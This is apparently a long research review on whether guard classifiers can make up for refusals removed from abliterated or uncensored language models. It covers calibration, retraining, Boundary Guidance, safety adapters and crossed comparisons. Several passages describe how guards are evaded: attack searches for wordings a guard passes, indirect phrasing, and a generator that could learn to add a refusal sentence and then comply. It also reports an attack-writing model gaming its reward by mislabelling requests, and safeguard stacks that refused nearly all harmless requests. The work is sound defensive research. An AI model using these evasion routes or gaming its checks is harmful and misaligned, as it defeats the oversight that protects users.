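If "unsafe" scores two units higher than "safe", the guard's confidence is 88% at temperature $T=1$ and 73% at $T=2$. The operator chooses the $T$ that best fits a set of labelled examples. Temperature scaling makes the stated confidence more realistic, but it doesn't change the ranking of the answers, so it can't help the guard catch more harm for a given number of false blocks.

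Contextual calibration needs no labelled examples. The operator gives the guard a blank text, treats any preference for one label as a bias, and divides each label's probability by its probability on the blank text. With two labels, this is equivalent to moving the threshold. Llama Guard 3 gives a blank exchange a 98.8% probability of being safe, so after the correction it would flag any answer whose original probability of being unsafe was above 1.2%. An original probability of 5% would become 81%.

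On requests, contextual calibration lowered the average calibration error (ECE) of five of the six guards tested, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. On answers, it raised the error of seven of the nine guards. The five guards most confident that a blank exchange was safe had the largest increases, between 6.6 and 21.9 points, probably because a blank exchange is safe and the method corrects a judgement that was already right.

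Temperature scaling worked better on answers, lowering the calibration error of eight of the nine guards, though mostly by only one to three points. The exception was MD-Judge, which was already the best calibrated. Liu and colleagues had chosen $T$ using XSTest, a set of requests, and applied it everywhere. They also tested this $T$ on WildGuardTest against one chosen from 100 examples in WildGuard's own training data. The table shows the ECE on answers.

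| Guard | Uncorrected | $T$ chosen on XSTest | $T$ chosen on 100 similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 14.2% | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 12.8% | 13.6% | 9.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 11.1% | 13.0% | 8.6% |

The borrowed examples made two of the three guards worse, while 100 examples from a similar source improved all three. This is a good reason to recalibrate on the stripped model's own answers, and labelling 100 of them takes little work.

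Some operators have promised not to read their users' conversations, so they can't label any. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) addressed this situation in *CorrectGuard* by training separate models to predict whether a guard's verdict was right. They used 13 datasets and always tested a predictor on a dataset it had not trained on. The three guards they tested were right 58 to 69% of the time. The best predictors, which used GPT-5.4 with ten worked examples, judged the guards' verdicts correctly 76 to 84% of the time.

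The predictors were better at ranking verdicts by reliability than at estimating how often the verdicts were right. Among the predictors that gave a probability, the average calibration error on unfamiliar data was at least 20%. Faulkner and colleagues advise against using these probabilities to estimate a guard's accuracy in deployment. But an operator who accepts only the verdicts that the best predictor ranks as most reliable can accept between 37.5% and 52% of all verdicts at an error rate of 15%, and could send the rest to a stronger guard. The study's data consisted mainly of requests and hidden instructions, so it is unknown how well the method works on a stripped model's answers.

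### Retraining the guard

If the guard still misses too much harmful content, the operator can train it further on the stripped model's answers. *Safe responses matter* (2026) takes this approach furthest, with a guard for models that accept images as well as text. The guard consists of small classifiers that use the generator's internal activations instead of its text. A language model labels the generator's own answers to train them. The guard passes an answer if more than half of the classifiers label it safe. Such a guard fits one generator closely, but needs retraining whenever that generator changes.

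In work at Apple, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, used two uncensored Dolphin models to help train a guard with only 300 million parameters. The Dolphin models wrote requests, and the guard classifies only requests. The study is therefore evidence that stripped models are useful for producing training data, but it provides no evidence about fitting an output filter to a stripped model's answers.

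The researchers trained a Dolphin model on requests the guard found difficult, had it write 10,000 more, and trained the guard on those. On ToxicChat, a set of real user requests, the guard's F1 fell from 68.6 to 57.2. But its area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well it ranks harmful requests above harmless ones across all thresholds, rose from 73.7 to 78.3. The guard ranked requests better after retraining, but its old threshold no longer suited its new scores. An operator should choose the threshold again after any retraining.

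In another version, Ilin and colleagues rewarded the Dolphin model for writing requests that the guard misclassified. The model learned to write harmful requests when asked for safe ones, and safe requests when asked for harmful ones, so the guard's "mistakes" were often correct classifications of mislabelled examples. After two rounds, the guard's F1 on ToxicChat had fallen to 47.0. Training examples generated to order need to be checked against their labels.

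Karne retrained Qwen3Guard with more success. Training on indirect, direct and blunt versions of each harmful request raised recall from 24% to 98% on the requests that Gemma answered. Training on the same requests without the rewordings raised it to only 42%. The guard also began to flag more harmless text, so Karne added harmless requests in the same range of wordings, and recall fell to 89%. Adding harmless requests that sound dangerous, a common remedy for false alarms, taught the guard to treat indirect wording as a sign of safety and undid the gains on other benchmarks.

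No published study appears to have retrained an output filter on a stripped text model's answers and then tested it on new answers. The matched-pair experiments suggest that the training set should contain both safe and harmful answers that the same generator gave to the same request. It should probably also include some of the guard's original training data, so that the guard keeps what it learned.

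### Training the generator to suit the guard

The operator can also leave the guard alone and train the generator to write answers that the guard finds easy to classify. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, call their version of this Boundary Guidance. The usual approach is to train a generator to avoid being blocked, but this can push harmful answers to just below the threshold, where the guard is least reliable. Boundary Guidance instead rewards answers that score far from the threshold in either direction:

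$$R(x,y)=u(x,y)+|t(x,y)-0.5|$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ the answer, $u$ a separate model's rating of how helpful the answer is, and $t$ the guard's probability that the answer is unsafe. An answer with $t = 0.52$ earns 0.02 from the second term, while answers with $t = 0.05$ and $t = 0.95$ both earn 0.45. The argument for this term is that blocking an answer and showing it are equally good at a well-chosen threshold. If a higher score means a higher chance of harm, one choice becomes clearly better as the score moves away from the threshold in either direction.

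Ball and Haupt trained four aligned models on 7,880 requests, using Llama Guard 2 as the guard. GPT-4.1 then rated what users would have received, and a blocked answer counted as harmless but unhelpful.

| Generator | Harmfulness before | Harmfulness after | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.27 | 0.17 | +0.13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.19 | 0.04 | +0.03 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.07 | 0.04 | +0.03 |
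| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.14 | 0.03 | −0.05 |

The system became less harmful in all four cases, with little change in helpfulness. Leaving out the helpfulness rating gave similar results for the three larger models, but the smallest began to refuse almost everything. Training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a weak guard, ShieldGemma 2B, lowered its helpfulness from 2.99 to 2.10.

In the experiment most relevant to stripped models, Ball and Haupt rewarded the generator for giving plainly unsafe answers to harmful requests, on the theory that the guard would catch them more easily. The models refused less often and answered more explicitly, but the guard didn't catch enough of the extra harm. The system became more harmful in three cases out of four, and harmfulness for the 14-billion-parameter model rose from 0.14 to 0.27. The result is relevant because this variant moves an aligned model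 towards being a compliant generator that relies on its guard.

Nobody appears to have tried Boundary Guidance on a stripped model. The guard may already score such a model's answers to plain harmful requests close to 1, in which case the reward would not push the model to change them. A confidently wrong guard is a larger danger, because training would reward the generator for harmful answers that the guard misses. If refusal wording makes the guard label harmful answers safe, as it does with WildGuard, the generator could learn to add a refusal sentence and then comply. An operator who tries this method should have people and a second guard judge the results. The Boundary Guidance experiment also limited training answers to 96 tokens, so it provides little evidence about harm that begins late in a longer answer.

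### Safety modules that can be detached

A module that works alongside the generator is a compromise between a separate guard and a retrained model. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (Krishna, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes small networks that take the generator's internal activations as input and leave its weights unchanged. One kind acts as a guard and added less than 1% to the generator's computation, while a separate guard of the generator's size would add 100%. On BeaverTails answers, the best of these modules scored 0.92 to 0.93 on AUC, a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Separate guards of the generator's size scored 0.91 to 0.94.

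Another kind of module changes what the generator writes. At each token, the system blends the generator's scores for the next token with the module's:

$$z=\lambda\,z_{\text{generator}}+(1-\lambda)\,z_{\text{module}}$$

With $\lambda=1$ the generator works alone, and with $\lambda=0$ the module chooses the words. The most successful setup used both kinds of module and switched on the second only if the guard module flagged the request as unsafe.

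Krishna and colleagues tested this on Zephyr 7B, whose developers had given it no explicit safety training. It is therefore a fair stand-in for a model whose safety training has been removed, although nothing was removed from Zephyr itself. In the table, a lower StrongREJECT score means less useful help with harmful requests, a higher JailbreakBench score means more safe answers, and MT-Bench measures the quality of ordinary conversation.

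| Version of Zephyr 7B | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench | MT-Bench | Added computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.58 | 15% | 7.07 | None |
| Conventional safety training | 0.04 | 66% | 6.37 | None |
| Modules, smaller version | 0.04 | 74% | 6.89 | Under 2% |
| Modules, larger version | 0.11 | 55% | 7.07 | Under 8% |

The smaller modules were at least as safe as conventional safety training and degraded ordinary answers less. An operator could also set $\lambda$ differently for different users, such as a security team and the general public. But if the guard module misses a harmful request, the switch fails and the unaligned generator answers it. Karne found that classifiers built on a model's activations also miss indirectly worded requests, by a wider margin than most text guards. The switch also doesn't prevent harmful answers to innocent questions, so a service with these modules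 would still need an output filter.

### When retraining puts alignment back

Retraining a guard doesn't change how compliant the generator is, but Boundary Guidance and the second kind of module can make the generator refuse again. The simplest way to check whether they have is to switch off the output filter and measure harmful compliance again. If further training brought the abliterated Llama model from the courts study back to the original model's 14.5% compliance rate, it would be refusing roughly as much as before the edit.

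That isn't necessarily a waste, because the new refusals may cover different requests. The operator should also test the requests it wants answered that the original model refused, such as translations of rulings on sexual offences. If the retrained model still answers these, it has the custom alignment that Hartford had in mind when he argued for starting from an uncensored model. If it refuses them, the operator has removed a behaviour and then rebuilt it, and would have done better to keep the original model.

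By this test, the modules on Zephyr count as alignment, since the system gives about as little harmful help as a model with conventional safety training. Unlike with that training, the operator can adjust or remove the modules without changing the generator. The modules also restore a second defence, so the system no longer relies entirely on its filters, as a stripped model does.

### Signs that the fit has broken

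A threshold or a retrained guard suits the generator as it was when it was tested. Replacing the generator is a reason to test again, but smaller changes can matter too. Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory, may change how the model words its answers. A new system prompt can add or remove warnings. Young kept the settings for choosing each next token the same for every model, because refusal is highly sensitive to them.

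After a change of weights, a quick check that needs no labelling is to compare the probabilities that the old and new versions assign to the same set of answers. Young used this method to measure how far each edit had moved a model on harmless prompts. A large difference is a good reason to repeat the full tests. A small one is only mildly reassuring, because a model can change its behaviour on harmful prompts while behaving the same on harmless ones.

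Logs from the service can also show that something has changed, though seldom what.

| Sign | Possible causes | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The guard blocks more ordinary answers | The new wording or format resembles harmful text | Have people label a sample of the blocked answers |
| The guard blocks fewer answers | The generator refuses more, users ask for less harm, or the guard misses more | Count the generator's refusals, then rerun a fixed set of harmful requests |
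| More scores fall near the threshold | The answers are less familiar to the guard | Choose the threshold again |
| Two guards disagree more often | At least one of them handles the new answers badly | Label the answers on which they disagree |
| Streaming alarms come later in the answer | Longer openings or more warnings before the harm | Measure the delay from onset to alarm and adjust the held-back text |

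A fall in the number of blocked answers is the easiest of these to misread, because it looks like an improvement. The fixed set of harmful requests, if large enough, can show whether the guard is instead missing more harmful answers. If a guard's miss rate rises from 10% to 20%, the difference is only just distinguishable from chance with 100 harmful answers from each version of the generator, but it is clear with 300 from each.

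The kind of guard determines which changes to the generator are risky. A separate text guard is affected only if the text changes. A module that works from the generator's activations may fail after quantisation even if the answers look the same. Boundary Guidance trains the generator to work with one guard, and Ball and Haupt leave open what happens when an operator replaces that guard. Until someone tests this, an operator who updates the guard should treat the generator and guard as a new system.

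## Comparing the arrangements side by side

Testing a guard on its own can't show whether it makes up for lost refusals, because that also depends on how the generator responds to the requests the guard misses. The direct test is to put the aligned model and the stripped model behind the same filters, send both the same requests, and count the harmful answers that reach the user. No published study appears to have done this in full with an abliterated text model and its original, but several have done part of it or something close.

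### Eight arrangements on one set of requests

The full comparison crosses two generators with four levels of filtering: no guard, an input filter, an output filter, and both. Each of the eight arrangements needs two figures, the residual harm rate on harmful requests and the share of harmless requests that get no answer, whether because the model refused or because a filter blocked them.

The eight arrangements cover both the bare-model standard and the same-guard standard. The two unguarded arrangements provide the compliance rates needed to calculate the break-even recall, and the single-filter arrangements provide a baseline for measuring what a second filter adds.

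Each model answers every request once, and the guard scores each request and each answer once. The operator can then calculate the results of all eight arrangements without running each one separately, because a harmful answer reaches the user only if every active filter passed the exchange. Cognetti and Krishnamachari used this method. They stored one answer to each of their 970 prompts, along with the guard's scores for all the prompts and for the 774 answers that were not refusals, and calculated the results for every arrangement and threshold from the stored data.

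Stored answers also remove a source of noise. When Alotaibi and Ahmed reran 700 prompts with settings that should have produced identical text, 6.3% of the answers differed. But reusing stored answers works only for filters that only block. If a safeguard rewrites the request or adds a warning to it, the operator has to run the whole system.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari's data show why the single-filter arrangements are worth calculating. In their gentler setup, an output filter checked 79 borderline answers. Without it, the system would have answered 47 of the 720 harmful prompts and refused 4 of the 250 harmless ones. With it, the system answered 40 harmful prompts and refused 10 harmless ones. The filter therefore stopped seven answers to harmful prompts and six to harmless ones, including an answer about choking an opponent in judo. It did not see the user's question, which may explain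 some of its mistakes.

Because both systems receive the same requests, the operator can focus on those where the results differ. Suppose that, out of 500 harmful requests, the stripped system lets harm through on 12 where the aligned system doesn't, and the reverse happens on 3. If the two were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time. This calculation, the exact McNemar test, can often detect a difference that two separate percentages would leave in doubt.

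### Why the deployed guard cannot be the judge

The comparison needs a judge of harmful answers that is separate from the guard. If the guard were the judge, every answer it let through would count as harmless, so its measured miss rate and the guarded stripped model's residual harm rate would both be zero. The unguarded aligned model would still have a positive rate, so the guarded stripped model would appear safer even with a very poor guard.

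Using a different guard with similar training as the judge causes a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful answers and the output filter misses 20 of them. The judge also misses 20 of the 100, including 12 that the filter missed. It then counts 80 harmful answers without the filter and 8 with it, so the filter appears to remove 90% of the harmful answers when it really removes 80%.

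The choice of judge matters less for ranking models than for measuring how often they give harmful answers. The two guards that Fang and colleagues used as judges ranked four generators in the same order, but their estimates of how often the least safe one gave harmful answers differed widely. Checking a model against a fixed-rate standard requires an accurate rate, as does comparing models whose harmful answers are not equally easy to recognise.

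A general language model with a written grading scheme avoids sharing a guard's training data, but it has other faults. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the same answer to their judge twice, the harmful-or-harmless label changed in 4.7% of cases, so they took the majority of five verdicts. The judge also refused to grade 240 of 8,003 answers, and a second model from another developer labelled 167 of those harmful. Counting the ungraded answers as harmless would have lowered the measured harm by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the safeguards they tested.

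That error would probably favour the stripped model in a crossed comparison. The model gives more of the explicit answers that an aligned judge may decline to grade, so more of its harmful answers would go uncounted.

One of the researchers then labelled 618 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. Most were difficult cases, where the five verdicts had split or the judge had refused. The researcher called 494 of the 618 harmful, compared with 402 under the automatic labels. Even among 80 answers on which all five verdicts had agreed, the researcher disagreed with the judge on 17.

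Human labelling is most useful on the answers that got past every filter, because the residual harm rate depends only on those, and they are usually a small fraction of the total. For the unguarded arrangements, labelling a random sample is enough to check how reliable the judge is.

### Guards tested on uncensored text models

Two studies have tested a safeguard on both an uncensored text model and an aligned one. Neither describes its uncensored model as abliterated.

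*SRD-GUARD* (Wang, Wan and Wang, 2026) describes the system closer to a deployed guard of the two, and it works on the request. A language model rewrites the request in five plainer versions, and four other models rate the original and each rewrite for risk from 0 to 10. If the average rating of any version reaches 6, the system blocks the request. If every average is below 3, the request passes unchanged. Otherwise, the system sends the generator either the original or the riskiest rewrite, with a warning attached.

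The researchers disguised 300 harmful requests in three ways each and sent them to an uncensored Llama 3 8B and to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an aligned model. Behind the safeguard, the uncensored model produced harmful output for 9%, 15% and 1.7% of the requests under the three disguises, an average of 8.6%. The aligned model produced none. The system also rejected some harmless but sensitive-sounding requests, 8% with the uncensored model and 12% with the aligned one.

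The guarded uncensored model compares more favourably with the unguarded aligned model. Given the improvements that Wang and colleagues report, DeepSeek without the safeguard must have produced harmful output for 14.8% to 52.5% of the disguised requests and refused 10% of the harmless ones. The guarded uncensored model therefore did better on the disguised requests on average, and refused slightly fewer harmless ones. It meets the bare-model standard on this test but fails the same-guard standard.

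The gap between 8.6% and zero can't be attributed to refusal training alone, because the two generators come from different developers and generations. The safeguard's design also favours the aligned model. The researchers report that the system detects nearly 93% of the harmful requests but deliberately passes some on with a warning, relying on the generator to refuse. An uncensored model is much less likely than an aligned one to act on that warning.

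A further experiment supports this explanation. Without the component that chooses between blocking, passing and warning, the system stopped 79.3% of the disguised requests with the uncensored model and 79.5% with the aligned one, so the aligned model's advantage almost vanished. An operator who puts such a system in front of an uncensored model should probably block the middle band instead of passing it on, even though this will block more harmless requests.

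*Safeguarding Large Language Models in Real-time with Tunable Safety-Performance Trade-offs* (Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich, 2025) makes a cleaner comparison of generators, Llama 3.1 8B and an uncensored version of the same model, but uses a less typical safeguard. Its method, SafeNudge, runs a small classifier on the generator's internal activations during writing. If the classifier detects harm, the system inserts a hidden sentence telling the model to correct itself, and the model continues writing.

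The test used 260 harmful requests and imitated cases in which a model's refusals had already failed. Llama Guard, which was not part of the safeguard, judged the answers. SafeNudge cut the share of unsafe answers by more than half for the aligned model, from 55.4% to 25.0%, but only by about an eighth for the uncensored one, from 82.7% to 72.3%. The uncensored model with SafeNudge still gave more unsafe answers than the aligned model without it, so it failed even the bare-model standard.

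Poor detection is unlikely to be the main reason, since the classifier caught 97% of harmful answers in a separate test. The hidden sentence relies on the model's own tendency to avoid harm, and the uncensored model had little of that left. A filter that blocked the same answers instead of trying to redirect them would probably have done much better, although Fonseca and colleagues did not test one.

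*ALIGNBEAM* (2026) offers a rare comparison of one guard in both positions, though not on an uncensored model. It reports results for Llama Guard on a Llama 3.1 8B model that handled only 35 to 53% of harmful requests safely by itself. With Llama Guard as an input filter, the figure rose to 90 to 100% across four test sets, and with it as an output filter, to 89 to 100%.

Good as these results look, they can't show which filter position is better, because the system also turned away nearly all harmless requests. On a set of 855 harmless requests that sound dangerous, it responded acceptably to 2.6% with the input filter and 0.1% with the output filter. The model responded acceptably to only 13.6% without any filter, so something was wrong with the model or the scoring before the guard was added.

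### A weakly and a strongly aligned model behind the same safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed's study comes closest to the crossed design, although neither of its generators is stripped. They paired seven safeguards with Vicuna 7B, which is weakly aligned, and Llama 2 7B, which refuses readily. One was an 8-billion-parameter guard that checked both requests and answers. The others were two filters on the wording of the request, two classifiers on the generator's activations, a cautionary system prompt, and a method that answers several altered copies of a request and follows the majority.

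The table gives the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer in the main test, a search for wordings that would get past each arrangement. Each cell is based on 300 attempts covering 100 harmful requests.

| Safeguards | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 14.7% |
| Guard only | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| The other six, without the guard | 57.3% | 6.3% |
| All seven | 2.3% | 0% |

On Vicuna, the guard accounted for nearly all the reduction in harmful answers. Five of the other six safeguards made no measurable difference on their own, and the sixth lowered the rate only to 65%. Vicuna with the guard was also much safer than Llama 2 without one. With the same guard, the two models gave nine and four harmful answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

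The result was very different in a second test, which searched for wordings in another way and made about a thirtieth as many tries per request. Vicuna behind the guard gave harmful answers in 19.3% of attempts. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the guard still stopped about 81% of attempts, but 78% failed in this test without any safeguard, so the guard had no clear effect. The test adapted its requests to the guard, which ordinary users don't do, so the result is better evidence about determined misuse than about everyday traffic. Alotaibi and Ahmed report this test only for Vicuna, so it is unknown how many requests Llama 2 would have refused after they got past the guard.

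The table should be read alongside the refusal rates for harmless requests. Vicuna alone refused 8 of 100 harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones. With the guard, 26 were refused, and with all seven safeguards, 83 were, compared with the 60 predicted from testing each safeguard separately. The other 23 got through every safeguard on its own and were refused only when the safeguards ran together. On a separate set of 400 harmless requests, the seven safeguards together refused 398.

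Llama 2 refused half of the harmless requests without safeguards and all of them with the full stack. With the full stack, it therefore got a perfect score on harmful requests while answering nothing in the test. Some of a strongly aligned model's apparent advantage may come from the kind of needless refusals that lead people to remove models' safety training.

### Whether safeguards fail on the same requests

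The value of a second safeguard depends on how closely its failures correlate with those of the first. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this correlation for all 21 pairs of their safeguards.

For the 15 pairs that did not include the guard, the correlations ran from 0.49 to 0.65. The researchers also ran the same test three times on Vicuna with no safeguards, and those runs correlated at 0.62 on average. Two safeguards were therefore no more alike in their failures than two runs without any safeguard, so the correlations are not good evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses. The highest pair exceeded the average without safeguards by 0.026, while the three estimates behind that average were spread over 0.094.

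Most of the correlation came from the requests themselves. Vicuna gives harmful answers to some requests much more readily than to others, whichever safeguards surround it. Adjusting for this lowered the average correlation among these pairs from 0.585 to 0.171. This experiment is therefore not enough to attribute the shared failures to any particular pairing. It also doesn't show that the safeguards fail independently, since even the baseline is far above zero.

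The six pairs that included the guard had correlations between 0.01 and 0.11. These low values are weak evidence of independence, because the guard failed so rarely in that test that there were almost no failures to correlate. In general, the method is least informative about the most effective safeguards.

The correlations also depend on whether a safeguard blocks anything. When the researchers gave all seven the same 800 reworded requests, two blocked none and returned Vicuna's own answers. Their failures correlated perfectly with each other and with the unguarded model's. Without the unguarded model for comparison, these two inactive filters would have appeared to share a deep weakness.

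Alotaibi and Ahmed directly tested four pairs of safeguards, none of which included the guard. No pair let through less harm than its better member did alone. The six safeguards together let through less harm than the best single one (57% against 65%). But the expected figure, based on each safeguard's separate results, was 47%, so the improvement was less than half of what was expected.

For a stripped model, the most important pair is an input filter and an output filter. This study did not measure that pair because its guard did both jobs. A stripped model answers nearly every request, so differences in how readily it complies would cause much less correlation between the two filters. The remaining correlation would come mainly from harm that is hard for both filters to detect. An operator can measure it from the stored scores alone.

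### Evidence from agents and 3D models

Training can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained models on harmless web and programming tasks to act as agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. The models became more capable but also more willing to carry out harmful tasks. After training on programming, Llama 3.1 8B refused 2.6% of harmful tasks, down from 15.2%.

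The table compares external guards with PING, a fix inside the model, for programming agents. PING starts each of the agent's responses with an automatically chosen phrase that encourages it to refuse harmful tasks. The success rates are for harmless tasks.

| Safeguard | Harmful tasks refused: Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful tasks refused: Gemini 2.0 Flash | Success rate: Llama 3.1 8B | Success rate: Gemini 2.0 Flash |
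|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 12.2% | 11.8% | 71.0% | 79.0% |
| WildGuard | 12.2% | 26.9% | 71.8% | 83.9% |
| PING | 35.6% | 69.5% | 68.6% | 79.0% |
| PING and Llama Guard 3 | 38.8% | 71.8% | 68.6% | 76.6% |
| PING and WildGuard | 39.1% | 80.8% | 68.6% | 79.0% |

Restoring some of the model's own refusals worked about three times as well as the better guard, and adding a guard to that gained another 2 to 11 points. But the guards are trained mostly on conversations, and this experiment tested them outside that field. Llama Guard 3 had also caught very few unsafe items in the code tests by Kang and colleagues. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a guard can't replace refusals in a field it wasn't trained for, but weak evidence about whether it can in chat.

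The combined figures also give a rough check on whether PING and the guards refuse tasks independently of each other. If PING and WildGuard did, the Llama agent would have refused about 43% of tasks with both, but it refused 39%. The Gemini agent would have refused about 78%, but it refused 81%. With PING and Llama Guard 3, both agents refused slightly fewer tasks than independence would predict. The overlap between the tasks PING and a guard refuse therefore varies with the agent as well as the guard.

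The other comparison concerns models that turn a photograph into a three-dimensional shape for printing. In *On the Generation and Mitigation of Harmful Geometry in Image-to-3D Models*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested filters with and without an aligned generator, retrained to produce a plain cube when given a picture of a weapon or other dangerous object. An input filter alone let through about 30% of the dangerous shapes. Adding the retrained generator brought this below 5%, and adding an output filter as well brought it below 1%. The two filters without the retrained generator let through about 6%.

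The safer arrangement wrongly blocked about 11% of harmless requests. The input filter alone blocked about 4%, so most of the wrongly blocked requests were due to the retraining. Liu and colleagues left out the retraining for a family of generators on which it worked badly, so the 1% and 6% figures may come from different generators. They also used an automatic scorer to choose the dangerous shapes that trained the output filter. If the same scorer measured what got through, the results overstate how well the filter works, because the scorer and the filter would tend to miss the same shapes.

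### How much the guard does and how much the generator does

The table collects the comparisons. Harm figures are the share of harmful requests or attempts that succeeded, except where the table says otherwise.

| Study | Arrangements and results | Closeness to a guarded stripped model |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Uncensored model with an input safeguard, 8.6%; aligned model with the same safeguard, 0%; aligned model alone, 14.8–52.5% | Close, but the generators are unrelated and the safeguard relies partly on refusals |
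| Fonseca and colleagues | Aligned model, 55.4% alone and 25.0% with the safeguard; uncensored version, 82.7% and 72.3% | Related generators, but the safeguard redirects answers instead of blocking them |
| Cognetti and Krishnamachari | Model that seldom refuses, 73.2% of harmful prompts answered alone, 2.4% with an input filter, 5.6% with selective output checks | Ordinary blocking filters, but a small model and no aligned version for comparison |
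| Alotaibi and Ahmed | Weakly aligned model, 74% alone and 3% with the guard; strongly aligned model, 14.7% and 1.3%; in a second test, the weakly aligned model 22% and 19% | Ordinary guard and a nearly complete crossed design, but no stripped model |
| *ALIGNBEAM* | 89–100% of harmful requests handled safely with a filter in either position | Ordinary guard, but the system turned away almost all harmless requests |
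| Hahm and colleagues | Harmful tasks refused: 12–27% with a guard, 36–70% with a fix to the model, 39–81% with both | Refusals lost by accident, and agents instead of chat |
| Liu and colleagues | Filters alone, about 6%; filters and an aligned generator, under 1% | The right comparison in a different medium, perhaps with different generators |

This evidence can be read as showing that the choice of generator hardly matters once the guard is good enough. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's main test, adding the guard to the weakly aligned model prevented far more harm than switching to the strongly aligned one. Cognetti and Krishnamachari's input filter stopped nearly all the harmful prompts that their compliant model would have answered.

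The opposing view is that the generator's refusals catch what the guard misses. In Karne's figures, used earlier to compare input filters, the aligned Gemma model refused about 40% of the indirectly worded harmful requests that WildGuard missed, and about three quarters of the directly worded ones. A stripped model would have answered most of these requests.

One way to weigh the two views is to measure how many times more harm the less aligned generator lets through than the more aligned one, first without safeguards and then with them. If adding safeguards brings this ratio down towards one, the guard is replacing the refusals. If the ratio stays the same or rises, the refusals still add protection that the guard doesn't provide.

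In Alotaibi and Ahmed's main test, the ratio fell from 5.0 to about 2.3 with the guard added, although the second figure rests on only 13 harmful answers. In the 3D study, it was at least six with the input filter alone and roughly the same with both filters. For SafeNudge, it rose from 1.5 to 2.9. Nothing harmful from Wang and colleagues' aligned model got past the safeguard, so the ratio can't be calculated, but the gap clearly remained.

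The kind of safeguard explains much of this pattern. SafeNudge and SRD-GUARD both rely on the generator to do part of the job, so they work worst on a generator that no longer refuses. In the two studies that allow the calculation, filters that only block didn't widen the gap, and in one they probably narrowed it. An operator of a stripped model should therefore choose a safeguard that blocks, and treat results from safeguards that warn or steer the generator as a poor guide to how well a blocking filter would work.

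The two views also apply to different requests. A good guard catches most plainly worded harmful requests, so the generator's refusals add little there. Refusals matter more for disguised and indirect requests, and most of all when someone has found a wording that the guard reliably passes. An aligned model may still refuse a request worded that way. A stripped model with only an input filter will give a harmful answer almost every time, and if there is an output filter, the answer is blocked only if that filter recognises it as harmful.
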